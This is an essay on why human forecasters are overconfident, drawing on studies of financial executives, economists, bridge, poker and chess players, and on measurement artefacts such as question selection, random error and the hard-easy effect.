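Studies of other financial forecasts also suggest overconfidence, though some measure calibration better than others. Ning Du and David Budescu found strong and persistent overconfidence in more than 200,000 forecasts of company earnings, according to Fordham University's *How over-confident are financial analysts?* A summary from the CFA Institute (2018) reports that actual earnings fell between analysts' lowest and highest forecasts about 45% of the time when researchers grouped the forecasts into 100-day periods, and about 35% with 50-day periods. These hit rates are low, but it is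 hard to tell from them how overconfident the analysts were, because an analyst who revises a forecast from $2.00 to $2.20 hasn't said how likely the result is to fall between the two.

Economists who state probabilities avoid this problem. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968 for the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Despite regular feedback, the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they were certain, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

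An analysis of the same survey offers some support for the predictability view. According to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed found that the forecasters were fairly accurate about the near term but overconfident about a year or two ahead. Since the same people made both sets of forecasts, a difference in ability can't explain this. But longer-range forecasts are harder to make and take longer to check, so the comparison doesn't fully separate predictability from feedback.

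### Calibration when nothing can be predicted

A forecaster who can't predict anything can still be calibrated by stating the base rate, just as someone calling coin tosses can by always saying "50%". This is a serious objection to explaining overconfidence by unpredictability.

The market's unpredictability limits how well anyone can forecast stocks, but it doesn't explain overconfidence. Someone who guesses which of two stocks will do better, and says 50% each time, will get a Brier score of 0.25. Nobody can get below that, because unpredictability rules out any resolution. If the same person says 80% each time, the score rises to 0.34, and the extra 0.09 is all miscalibration.

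An executive who knew nothing about the coming year could also have quoted the middle 80% of past returns as a range. By definition, that range would have contained the actual return in 80% of the periods from 1950 to 2011. It would probably have done somewhat worse in the turbulent years of the survey, but far better than 36%.

The executives knew one part of the base rate, the average return, but misjudged how far a single year can stray from it. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the survey data and found that their average forecast was a return of about 5%, which was also the average return over the same period.

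This error is odder than a failure to pick winning stocks, because the size of market swings is partly predictable. Hemlin (2016) had professionals and non-professionals forecast both the return and the volatility of Swedish stock indices and sectors over three months. The professionals predicted returns worse than chance, but both groups predicted volatility better than chance. The stock market can thus be close to a zero-validity environment for predicting the direction of prices, yet more regular for judging how wide a forecast range should be.

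Executives don't have to estimate volatility themselves, because a published index, the VIX, tracks the S&P 500 volatility implied by option prices. Sonsino and Roth (2025), in *The decrease in confidence with forecast extremity*, examined a large panel of forecasts by chief financial officers and found that the officers gave wider ranges when they expected the market to move a lot in either direction. The wider ranges made them less overconfident, but the optimistic officers still discounted the VIX by more than half.

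People may not fall back on the base rate because their confidence comes from other information. Kahneman and Klein argue that people often feel confident because their information fits together well, whether or not it is any good. Torngren and Montgomery's results fit this account. The professionals seemed to base their forecasts on particular facts about each company, without realizing how unreliable those facts were for predicting the next month's price. The laypeople mostly went by past price movements. The professionals' extra knowledge helped them explain each stock more convincingly but did not improve their forecasts.

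Kahneman had a similar experience as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no validity. This was more feedback than most professionals ever get on their performance, yet he still felt confident that he could tell how each new candidate would do.

If confidence depends on how good the story is, it won't fall when the world becomes harder to predict. The executives' forecasts roughly fit this pattern. They widened their ranges somewhat when markets were volatile, mostly by allowing for larger losses, but not nearly enough. Their ranges contained 51% of returns in quarters when the VIX was below its median, but only 23% in quarters when it was above. In the survey for the first quarter of 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis, none of the 280 executives gave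 a range that contained the next year's return.

Predictability affects calibration indirectly. People who feel about 80% sure of every judgment will be calibrated in a job where they are right 80% of the time and overconfident in a job where they are right half the time. This explanation also assumes that people in the less predictable job never find out that 80% is too high.

### How long chance can hide an error

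Defenders of the predictability view can answer that noise slows learning. Suppose a person keeps saying 80% and is right 70% of the time. After ten cases, they will probably have been right six, seven or eight times, and a calibrated person who said 80% would expect to be right eight times.

Statistics gives a rough idea of how many cases it takes to notice. If the true success rate is q, the observed rate over n independent cases has a standard error of

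√(q(1 − q)/n)

A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously when it reaches two standard errors. Here q is 0.7 and the gap between the stated and true rates is 0.1, so

2 × √(0.7 × 0.3/n) = 0.1

n = 4 × 0.21/0.01 = 84

With 84 cases, this person still has only about a 50% chance of seeing a gap that large, because luck may make the record look better than it should. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 170 cases. The person must have said 80% in all of them, and somebody must have kept count.

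How long that takes depends on the job. The table applies the same formula to people who always say 80% but differ in how often they are right.

| How often they are right | Cases needed | One case a day | One a month | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 300 | 10 months | 25 years | 300 years |
| 70% | 84 | 12 weeks | 7 years | 84 years |
| 60% | 24 | 24 days | 2 years | 24 years |
| 50% | 12 | 12 days | 1 year | 12 years |

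A person who makes one such forecast a day can discover a ten-point error within a few months, but someone who makes one a year would need a lifetime. Making more forecasts at once doesn't help much if they all depend on the same event. For example, a fall in the whole market affects all of a fund manager's forecasts for thirty stocks.

This is a good reply, but it supports the feedback explanation more than the predictability explanation. The number of cases needed depends only mildly on how unpredictable the outcomes are. To detect a ten-point gap, a person who is right 50% of the time needs 100 cases, and one who is right 90% of the time needs 36. That difference is less than threefold, whereas going from yearly to daily cases speeds up learning 365 times. The yearly forecaster's mistake persists mostly because of the wait between outcomes.

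Noise also cannot explain errors as large as the executives'. They were 80% confident in their ranges but right only 36% of the time, and by the same formula that gap reaches two standard errors after about five independent cases. The approximation is crude for so few cases, but an executive who wrote down a range every year should have become suspicious within a decade at most.

### Learning in the right direction, but not enough

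Some forecasters answer the same survey for years, so researchers can follow how they respond to each outcome. Boutros and colleagues tracked individual executives and found that after the market's return fell outside an executive's range, the next range was 2.0 points wider on average. But the starting width was only 12.3 points, while a range based on past returns would be about 40 points wide. At that rate, an executive would need 14 misses in a row to reach a sensible width.

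The executives also learned less over time. They widened their ranges by 3.0 points after their first miss, but by their ninth they no longer widened them at all. Those who started out most overconfident changed the least. In another version of the paper, which Benefits Canada quotes, the executives widened their ranges more, by about 7.5 points on average, but they would have needed to add another 23.1 points, and even those with the longest records never widened theirs enough.

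Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model of Bayesian learning, in which people revise a belief more when the evidence against it is strong and less when they already held it firmly. An executive who is nearly sure that the market moves little will treat a crash as a freak event. On this account, the executives are learning rationally from a bad starting point and would become calibrated with enough time.

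Since 2003, German finance professionals in a monthly survey have given a range that they are 90% sure will contain the German stock index, the DAX, six months later. In *The Dynamics of Overconfidence*, Deaves, Lüders and Schröder examined the survey's first two years. They found that forecasters grew more overconfident after a success, and that those with more market experience were more overconfident than those with less. They had thought that frequent, unambiguous feedback might have made these forecasters better calibrated, and that the market would have driven out the worst.

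Two years was a short time to judge them. Deaves and colleagues noted that, because the six-month periods overlap, collecting even a bare minimum of independent outcomes would take ten years. *Learning to be overprecise* (Merkle and Schreiber, 2024) covered twenty years and more than 40,000 forecasts. The professionals were overconfident throughout, and as a group they showed no sign of learning. In a talk on the results, Merkle said that 42% of their 90% ranges contained the outcome.

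The German forecasters adjusted in the right direction, narrowing their ranges after a hit and widening them after a miss, but they reacted equally strongly to both. Suppose a forecaster takes a point off the range after every hit and adds a point after every miss. The range will keep shrinking as long as hits outnumber misses, and will settle only when the two are equally common, at a hit rate of 50%. For the hit rate to settle at 90%, where there are nine hits for every miss, the forecaster would have to add nine points after a miss for each point removed after a hit.

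Equal reactions to hits and misses are hard to reconcile with rational learning. Someone who expects to be right 90% of the time learns much more from a miss than from a hit, so a miss should prompt a much larger change. Merkle and Schreiber think self-attribution bias fits the data better, with forecasters crediting their hits to skill and blaming their misses on bad luck. The data can't show what the forecasters were thinking, but the excuse is easy to believe in an unpredictable market because luck decides many of the outcomes.

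Some forecasters do learn how much uncertainty to allow for. Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters became more certain about output growth between the 1980s and the early 1990s. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, attributes this to their gradually learning that the economy had become steadier. This took them years, and it was easier than learning to be less confident.

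Every month, the German professionals had a public number that clearly showed whether they had been right. This feedback met every condition of the feedback explanation except speed. They would have done better with a table of past returns and no feedback, if they had treated their forecast as one of many similar cases and asked how often such ranges contain the actual return.

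## Practice with probabilities, and the case of bridge players

The German finance professionals saw a clear result every month and still never made their ranges wide enough. One possible reason is that forecasters face no penalty for a bad answer in a survey. According to the practice explanation, people learn to state good probabilities when their work makes them judge odds repeatedly, and seeing outcomes promptly does little to help anyone else. Bridge players are the usual example because they have to judge odds on almost every deal.

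In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), the psychologist Gideon Keren argued that good calibration requires more than practice and feedback. The cases a person judges must also resemble each other, and the job must require judging odds.

A lesson carries over from one case to the next only if the cases are similar. Every bridge deal uses the same 52 cards and the same rules, so a player who was too sure of one hand has learned something about similar hands. The quiz questions used in laboratory studies of confidence have less in common. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, give the capital of Brazil and the longest river in Europe as typical examples, and being wrong about the first teaches a person nothing about the second.

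*Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) proposes similar conditions. Wright and his colleagues think people learn to judge probabilities more easily when the events all relate to one underlying model, as rain relates to a model of the weather. But they suggest that a lack of outcome feedback may be the most important obstacle to learning, so their view is closer to the feedback explanation than Keren's was.

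### From a hunch to a number

Keren divided a probability judgment into two steps. A person forms a sense of how likely something is, then turns that sense into a number. Experience with the subject should improve the first step, but not necessarily the second. An experienced mechanic may know which cars will soon break down and still not know whether "probably" means 60% or 90%.

How people express a belief can affect how well calibrated they are. In the 1980s, Wright and colleagues asked 36 students to forecast events such as the pound falling below one dollar within two months. Of these students, 29 were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. They presumably held much the same beliefs either way, so the trouble with odds probably arose when they put a number on those beliefs. Odds are awkward for beginners because 90% is 9 to 1 but 99% is 99 to 1.

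Knowing the rules of probability doesn't seem to improve calibration. A card player can use these rules to calculate that the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a full pack is 4/52 × 3/51, or about 0.45%. The rules also require that the chances of rain and no rain add up to 100%. But in two studies that Wright and colleagues describe, people whose probabilities followed such rules more closely were no better calibrated. A person can follow the rules and still be badly calibrated, as someone in a desert would be if they forecast a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning.

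### What a bridge player has to judge

Four people play bridge in two partnerships. Each player gets 13 cards and plays one in each of 13 rounds, called tricks. The best card wins the trick. Before play begins, the partnerships compete in an auction by promising to win a certain number of tricks. The last and highest promise is the contract. One member of the partnership that made it, the declarer, then plays both their own cards and those of their partner, the dummy, and tries to win at least that many tricks. The other two players, the defenders, try to stop the declarer. Everyone at the table learns within minutes whether the declarer has succeeded.

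The scoring makes the players judge odds during the auction. Suppose a partnership expects to win either nine or ten tricks with spades as trumps. Promising ten and winning ten scores 420 points, because contracts at that level earn a large bonus. Promising only eight and winning ten scores 170. If the partnership wins just nine tricks, it loses 50 points on the ten-trick contract but would have gained 140 on the eight-trick one. Bidding higher therefore gains 250 points when ten tricks come in and costs 190 when they don't. It pays if the chance of ten tricks is greater than

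190/(250 + 190) ≈ 43%

(These are the scores for a partnership that is not "vulnerable", a status that raises both bonuses and penalties. Tournaments that rank players by comparing results across tables have different thresholds.)

Defenders have to judge odds too. A defender who expects the contract to fail can "double" it, which raises the stakes. If the ten-trick contract fails by one trick, doubling increases the declarer's loss from 50 points to 100. If the contract succeeds, doubling raises the declarer's score from 420 to 590. The defender risks 170 points to gain 50, so they should be at least 77% sure the contract will fail. A defender who feels 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time will lose points on average by doubling.

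Once the dummy's cards are face up, the declarer can work out some of the chances exactly. If the defenders hold five cards of a suit between them, the cards will split three and two about 68% of the time. A declarer who needs both that split and a particular king to be on the left has a 34% chance. If either is enough, the chance is 84%. Good players know many of these figures by heart.

But bridge players seldom say such numbers aloud during a deal, and the players in the studies had to make a harder judgment. In the Warsaw experiment by Krawczyk and Wilamowski, whose basic version replicated Keren's, players wrote down the chance that the declarer would make the contract. They did this as soon as the auction ended, when each had seen only 13 cards and heard the bids.

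### Experts and amateurs

Keren's expert bridge players were well calibrated. Wright and colleagues list his study with others that found very good calibration in people who forecast the weather, interest rates and horse races.

Amateurs have done much worse. At four amateur tournaments in Warsaw in 2019, Krawczyk and Wilamowski collected 2,318 forecasts from 190 players. Declarers made about 40% of the contracts that forecasters had rated impossible or very unlikely, and only about 75% of those rated certain or almost certain. The regression results imply that forecasts were roughly eight points too high on average, but this average combines overestimates and underestimates.

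The players knew something about their chances, because the contracts they thought safe succeeded far more often than the ones they thought hopeless. But their estimates covered nearly the whole scale, while the actual success rates varied much less. At each extreme, a player who always said 60% would have had a better Brier score. The players seem to have had trouble expressing their judgments as probabilities, as well as judging the chances themselves. Some may have written "100%" when they meant that they would be surprised if the contract failed.

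All four players at a table could judge the same contract, so there were fewer contracts than forecasts. The forecasts still cover at least 580 contracts, too many for luck to explain why so many "certain" ones failed.

### Experience without calibration

The Warsaw amateurs are a problem for the feedback explanation. They played 27 deals in a tournament and, like experts, learned within minutes whether each contract had succeeded. Someone who plays that much once a week sees about 1,400 results a year. If frequent, prompt and unambiguous outcomes were enough, regular players would be calibrated even if they were not experts.

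The amateurs are also a problem for the practice explanation, because they play under the same rules as experts and make the same kinds of bids. Keren's conditions suggest that playing for years is not the same as practicing probabilities. A player who bids by habit and forgets the hands can see thousands of contracts succeed or fail without judging the odds. Another player with as much experience gets that practice by working out the chances, checking them afterward and arguing about them with a partner.

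Wagenaar and Keren (1985) had already compared professional blackjack dealers with statistical experts and lay people in *Calibration of probability assessments by professional blackjack dealers*. A dealer sees thousands of hands in a working week, all from the same cards. Yet Wright and colleagues report that the dealers were no better calibrated than lay people when they judged how often certain types of hand occur. Wagenaar and Keren suggested that the dealers had no motive to pay attention to the outcomes. Casino rules determine when a dealer takes another card, so dealers can do the job perfectly without knowing the odds.

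The evidence from the dealers makes it more believable that experience can fail to teach people anything about odds, but it doesn't show that this happened to the bridge amateurs. Comparing experts with amateurs can't show it either, because the two groups differ in at least three other ways that could produce the same result.

Experts know more about bridge and can infer more about the hidden cards from the bids, so they may start with a better hunch, and any practice with numbers would add to that advantage. Selection may also contribute. Overconfident players lose points, so people who already judge odds well are more likely to win and become experts. Amateurs also make more mistakes in play, and an amateur declarer may lose a safe contract by miscounting the trumps. An amateur forecaster who considers only the cards, without allowing for such mistakes, will be overconfident.

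A better test would follow the same amateurs over time. During a season, half of them could write down the percent chance of making each contract and review the results, while the other half played as usual. If calibration comes from practice with probabilities rather than skill at bridge, the first group should become better calibrated even if its bridge doesn't improve. Laboratory training studies are closer to this design than comparisons of experts with amateurs are.

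### Paying players to be accurate

The amateurs may not have been trying to give accurate probabilities. Players lose nothing by writing a wrong probability on a researcher's card, and a player who is thinking about the next trick may write down the first number that comes to mind. Krawczyk and Wilamowski tested this explanation by paying some of the Warsaw players for accuracy.

At two of the four tournaments, three randomly chosen players each received 100 złoty (about €23) regardless of their forecasts. At the other two, three randomly chosen players received up to 200 złoty depending on the Brier score of their forecasts. Players there knew that accuracy affected the payment, but the organizers did not explain the formula in detail.

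Payment made no significant difference. Krawczyk and Wilamowski conclude that the poor calibration may reflect intellectual limits rather than a lack of motivation, though they add that the prizes may have been too small. They do look small. If the payment rose evenly as the Brier score improved, a player who cut their score from 0.25 to 0.20 would have added 10 złoty to their possible prize. Only three of about 40 players won prizes, so the improvement would have been worth less than one złoty on average.

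Another problem is that one of the study's two accuracy measures, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rewards exaggerated certainty. If payment had led overconfident players to lower their forecasts to the right level, their accuracy could have appeared to fall by this measure.

The other measure was the plain difference between forecast and outcome, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. Payment reduced the average overestimate by 2.4 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The experiment therefore gives no sign that small prizes help, but it is poor evidence that motivation doesn't matter. It also had no expert group, so it can't show whether experts would have done better on the same deals.

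The same experiment gives better evidence about wishful thinking. The declarer and the dummy both want the contract to succeed, and the defenders want it to fail. If hope affects forecasts, declarers and dummies should both give the contract a higher probability of success than defenders do. If players overrate their own skill, only declarers should, because the dummy has no influence on the play. Krawczyk and Wilamowski found that all three gave very similar forecasts, so a desire to win can't explain why the amateurs' curve was so flat.

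### Poker players and the odds of a hand

Poker players also have to judge odds, but they often get worse feedback than bridge players. In Texas Hold'em, the most popular form of poker, players who don't like their chances can fold, giving up the hand and any money they have bet on it. They often don't find out whether their cards would have won, because the other players may not show theirs. This selective feedback should make learning difficult.

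In *Probability estimation in poker*, Liley and Rakow (2010) asked 69 moderately experienced players across three studies to estimate, early in a hand, their chance of ending up with the best cards. Players can't work this out exactly in their heads, but the researchers were able to calculate it. They could therefore compare each estimate with the true probability rather than with the outcome of a single hand, which depends partly on luck.

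The estimates were good. For more than five-sixths of the players, the correlation between estimated and true probabilities was above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. When Liley and Rakow averaged the players' estimates for each hand, the correlation rose to 0.96. A high correlation doesn't establish calibration, since a player whose estimates were all 20 points too high would still have a correlation of 1. But the players overestimated their chances only slightly, mainly on hands where the true chance was below 70%.

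They still tended to rely a little too much on their own two cards and to take too little account of how many opponents they faced. If no one folds, a pair of aces, the best possible starting hand, beats one random hand about 85% of the time but beats nine random hands only about 31% of the time. Players may give too little weight to the number of opponents because they can see their own cards but have to imagine everyone else's.

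These players were at most moderately experienced, yet they seem to have judged chances better than the bridge amateurs did. One possible reason, based on Keren's conditions, is that poker hands resemble each other and a player deciding whether to call a bet has to weigh the chance of winning against the price. The comparison is imperfect because the poker question was only about cards, whereas a bridge contract also depends on how well three people play them. Comparing the poker estimates with true probabilities instead of outcomes also removes the luck that makes any small set of bridge results look erratic.

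### Judging the cards and judging oneself

Poker players forecast much less accurately when the question is about themselves. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, surveyed players before two poker tournaments at a California casino in 2004. They asked players what percentage of the field they would outlast, and paid them for accurate answers. On average, the players placed themselves 7 to 10 percentiles too high, and their forecasts were not significantly related to where they finished.

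Luck can explain the second result, because one bad hand can knock a strong player out of a tournament, but it explains the first less easily. Half the field must finish in the bottom half, so a player who knew nothing about the competition could have said 50% and been right on average. This is another case of people doing worse than the base rate, which here they could have worked out without any data.

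Better information about rivals helped only partly. Park and Santos-Pinto studied a chess tournament in Portugal where the organizers posted every player's rating at the door. Players' forecasts of their own placing predicted the results to some extent, but were still 6 to 7 percentiles too high.

People have little chance to learn from one tournament, so repeated events provide a better test. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons (2013) followed members of a bridge club for two months. The club played duplicate bridge, in which different tables play the same deals, so a pair's score depends much less on the luck of the cards. The players predicted their results before each session and learned their actual results afterward. They kept predicting scores that were too high, and the weaker players overestimated the most.

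Simons suggests that the players were irrationally optimistic and expected to do better than usual this time. Lack of information doesn't seem to have been the problem, although a player who came once a week would have seen only eight or nine results in two months. The players knew how good they were compared with the others, and their memory of past scores was unbiased, so they could have predicted their usual score.

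This feedback was better than what most professionals get, because it compared each player's prediction with the result. The players were also experienced at a game that involves judging odds, but they did not apply anything they had learned about probability from bridge to predicting their own scores. Keren's idea of related cases may explain why, since predicting whether a contract will succeed and predicting one's own score are different tasks.

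Much longer experience doesn't remove the optimism either. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025) covers 3,388 tournament chess players with an average of 18.8 years' experience. Each has an Elo rating, a public number that rises and falls with their results. On average, the players put their true ability 89 points above their rating, which is equivalent to expecting about 63 points from 100 games against someone with the same rating.

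Some of them could have been improving faster than their ratings showed, but a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. As in bridge, the best players judged themselves most accurately; the top-rated players were calibrated, while the lowest-rated overestimated themselves the most. The comparison again can't show whether good judgment made the best players strong or came from being strong.

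## The view that measurement creates much of the difference

The lowest-rated chess players overestimated themselves the most, but part of that pattern could come from how researchers measure overconfidence. A rating depends partly on luck. Players on a bad run have ratings below their true strength, so they look overconfident even if they judge themselves perfectly, and players on a good run look too modest. According to the measurement explanation, similar effects distort much of the research on calibration. Measured calibration may then differ between professions partly because researchers chose different cases, asked for confidence in different ways and analysed the answers differently.

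### Tricky questions

In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued that people judge the reliability of their own knowledge quite well, but look overconfident because researchers ask them unusually tricky questions.

Their theory describes how people judge which of two German cities is larger. Someone who remembers the populations answers from memory. Anyone else looks for a cue, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the Bundesliga, the top German league. The researchers checked this cue for West German cities with more than 100,000 people. When only one city in a pair had a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. The theory assumes that people learn such frequencies from everyday experience, so someone who relies on the cue will choose the city with the team and feel about 91% sure.

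With randomly chosen pairs, this person would be calibrated. But quiz writers like exceptions. They are more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, than to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. Suppose a quiz has 100 pairs in which the soccer cue applies, and the writer chose them so that the cue gives the wrong answer in 40. The person will still feel 91% sure of each answer but will get only 60% of them right.

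To test the theory, Gigerenzer and his colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One was a general-knowledge quiz of 50 questions from an earlier study. For the other, the researchers drew 25 cities at random and asked about all 300 possible pairs.

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge quiz | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
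| Random pairs of cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |

When students said they were certain, they were right 72% of the time on the quiz and 91% of the time on the cities. A second experiment with 97 other students gave similar results, with overconfidence of about 15 points on the quiz and 3 on the cities.

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. On the quiz, the first group's estimates were about one too low on average, whereas their confidence in individual answers overstated the number correct by about seven. On the city questions, their estimates were about nine too low. Gigerenzer and his colleagues think the students based these estimates on their experience of earlier tests, which tend to be tricky. If so, the students knew that quizzes contain traps but didn't use this knowledge when judging individual answers. The researchers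 themselves point out that overconfidence on the quiz was therefore more than an artefact of the questions.

According to both this theory and the feedback explanation, people's confidence will be about right if they learned from cases like the ones they now have to judge. In Hogarth's terms, everyday life is the learning setting and the quiz is the target setting, and the person who writes the quiz creates the mismatch between them.

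Later studies mostly supported the claim about question choice. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed 130 sets of results from two-choice general-knowledge questions. In 35 of them, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. In the other 95, they had not done this or had not reported doing it. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 72% of the randomly drawn questions right and only 64% of the others. Overconfidence was therefore one percentage point in the first group and nine in the second.

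### Random error in stated confidence

Random error in the probabilities people state, like tricky questions, can make them look overconfident when they are not. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) set out to reconcile two conflicting sets of findings. Studies of how people revise their opinions had generally found them too cautious, whereas studies of calibration had found them too confident. Random error can produce both results.

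Suppose a person makes 1,200 judgments and has a perfectly calibrated hunch about each one. In 400 cases the hunch is 60%, in 400 it is 70%, and in 400 it is 80%. Putting a number on a hunch is hard, so the person states the right number only half the time. A quarter of the time the number is ten points too low, and a quarter of the time it is ten points too high. A researcher who groups the judgments by stated probability will find this:

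| Stated probability | Number of cases | Cases that came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 60% | 300 | 190 | 63% |
| 70% | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| 80% | 300 | 230 | 77% |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The person looks overconfident at 90% because every report of "90%" began as a hunch of 80%. Events given 50% happen more than half the time because those reports came out lower than the hunches behind them. This effect, called regression to the mean, flattens the calibration curve even though the person's hunches are perfectly calibrated.

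The researcher could instead group the judgments by their true probability. The errors in this example would then cancel out, and the average stated probabilities would be 60%, 70% and 80%. Errors can't cancel near the ends of the scale. Someone who is rightly certain can only err downward from 100%, so their average stated probability will be too low and they will look underconfident. The same noisy judgments can look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how the researcher groups them.

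One reply is to use a measure that doesn't require sorting. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, recommend the oldest and simplest measure, which is average confidence minus the overall share of correct answers. In the example, both are 70%, so this measure correctly shows no overconfidence.

Another reply, from Harvey (1997), is that people who call overconfidence a regression effect seem to use the word to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The difference matters to a psychologist who wants to know whether people's thinking is biased, but much less to anyone who relies on those people's advice. Brenner and his colleagues imagine a lawyer who tells clients they have a 99% chance of winning, but whose clients win 75% of the time. A client who loses has reason to be upset whether the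 lawyer is biased or merely careless with numbers.

The person in the table really is miscalibrated by the usual definition, because events they give a 90% chance happen 80% of the time. Random error is therefore one possible cause of poor calibration, and practice might correct it. Weather forecasters turn hunches into probabilities every working day. If this makes their probabilities less erratic, their calibration curves will become steeper even if they learn nothing more about the weather.

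The same rate of error distorts calibration more when the event is rare. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have a 2% chance of a disease and 100 have a 50% chance. The doctor can tell the two groups apart but, in one case out of ten, writes down the wrong group's number. Then 180 patients get "50%", but half of them belong in the low-risk group, and only about 47 of the 180 (26%) have the disease. If there had been 500 patients in each group, the same rate of error would have had little effect, and 45% of the patients given "50%" would have had the disease.

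Rain and successful bridge contracts are common, while many of the diseases doctors look for are rare. Clinicians could therefore have worse calibration curves than forecasters and bridge players even if all three were equally good at turning their judgments into probabilities. The simple measure doesn't fully solve this problem. The doctor's average stated probability is 10.6%, although only 6.8% of the patients have the disease. This happens because there are many more low-risk patients whose estimates can err upward than high-risk patients whose estimates can err downward.

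### Why harder questions produce more overconfidence

People become more overconfident as questions get harder, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. On two-choice questions, they tend to be overconfident when they get fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they get more.

The effect gave critics another way to explain the Konstanz results. Overconfidence may have disappeared on the random city questions only because they were easier than the quiz. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had also picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the quiz questions, and the students were overconfident on those too. The researchers concluded that overconfidence depended on how the questions were selected and not on their subject, but critics could reply that it depended on difficulty instead of selection.

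Juslin and his colleagues answered that much of the hard-easy effect is a product of measurement. One cause is that the confidence scale for two-choice questions runs from 50% to 100%. People who are only guessing will be right half the time, so any error in stating their confidence makes them look overconfident, while any error by people who know all the answers makes them look underconfident.

The other cause is that the share of correct answers enters the calculation twice, once as the measure of difficulty and again as part of the measure of overconfidence. Suppose people are 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run. Some happen to get questions that don't suit them and score 70%, so they look five points overconfident. Others are lucky and score 80%, so they look five points underconfident. A graph of these results would show a perfect hard-easy effect, although everyone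 is calibrated.

Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, used half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence, so that bad luck in one half did not affect the other. Across eight topics, no significant hard-easy effect remained.

Juslin and his colleagues applied the same method to 17 of their own sets of random questions and also corrected for effects at the ends of the scale. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by about six points for every ten-point fall in the share of correct answers. Afterward it rose by two points, which was not statistically significant, but the margin of error was wide enough to allow a rise of nearly five points. They also warn that each correction relies on assumptions whose errors may add up.

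Difficulty is a particular problem for comparisons that include stock forecasters. Someone who has to pick the better of two stocks is close to guessing, so they have no room to be underconfident on a scale that starts at 50%. A weather forecaster who gives the chance of rain on a scale from 0 to 100% can err in either direction on most days.

### Overconfidence that survives random sampling

Randomly sampling questions does not remove overconfidence at every level of difficulty, as it would if tricky questions were the whole explanation. Brenner and his colleagues cite an experiment by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who drew pairs of American states at random and asked people which had the larger population. People were 75% confident on average and right 68% of the time. They were more overconfident when asked which state had the higher voting rate or level of education, and their answers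 to those questions were little better than guesses.

Brenner and his colleagues wrote in 1996 that they knew of no evidence that random sampling reduces overconfidence except by making the questions easier. Juslin and his colleagues provided such evidence in the later review, where they compared hard sets of randomly sampled questions with non-random sets that were equally hard. People answered 65% of the questions correctly in both, but they were overconfident by five points on the random sets and ten on the others. The choice of questions therefore seems to account for about half of the overconfidence on hard questions, and some of the remaining five points probably comes from the scale and from random error.

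Another test is to ask about events that researchers can't select for being tricky, such as upcoming basketball games, because nobody knows in advance which will end in a surprise. In a study that Gigerenzer and his colleagues discuss, people predicted game results less accurately than they answered general-knowledge questions, yet were less overconfident about the games. This is the reverse of the hard-easy effect and fits the claim that quizzes contain too many tricky questions.

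But Brenner and his colleagues point to other natural predictions in which people were overconfident, including economists' forecasts of recession, amateurs' forecasts of bridge contracts and physicians' judgments about pneumonia. Nobody chose these cases to mislead the forecasters. The selection argument is therefore a much stronger objection to general-knowledge quizzes than to studies of people at work. It could still apply to studies that give clinicians written case histories, if the researchers chose those cases because they were surprising.

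### Ranges and two-choice questions

Overconfidence is much larger when people give a range for an unknown number than when they choose between two answers. In the early experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time but missed it 20 to 50% of the time. According to *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?* (2008), people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time. That is a gap of about 40 points, compared with nine for two-choice questions that researchers had not drawn at random.

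Soll and Klayman (2004) asked whether random error could explain such a large gap. Uneven widths do cause some overconfidence, because narrowing a range loses more true values than widening it by the same amount gains. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, and half of their 80% ranges are 0.5 times the right width while the rest are 1.5 times the right width. The average width is right, but the narrow ranges will contain 48% of the true values and the wide ones 95%, so the ranges will contain 71% overall instead of 80%.

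Soll and Klayman found a simpler main cause, which was that people's ranges were systematically too narrow for what they knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. On a bell curve, an 80% range of that width would contain the true value about 39% of the time. The American financial executives were right at a similar rate, 36% of the time, and their average range was about a third as wide as the spread of past returns.

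One possible reason is that people rely on a few remembered cases. Hansson, Juslin and Winman, in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, attribute the difference between formats to naive sampling, in which people treat a small sample as if it represented the whole population. A small sample gives the right proportion on average, but it usually leaves out the extremes. If someone recalls four years of market returns at random and uses the worst and the best as a range, another randomly chosen year has only a 3 in 5 chance of falling inside it. The same four years would give an unbiased estimate of how often the market rises.

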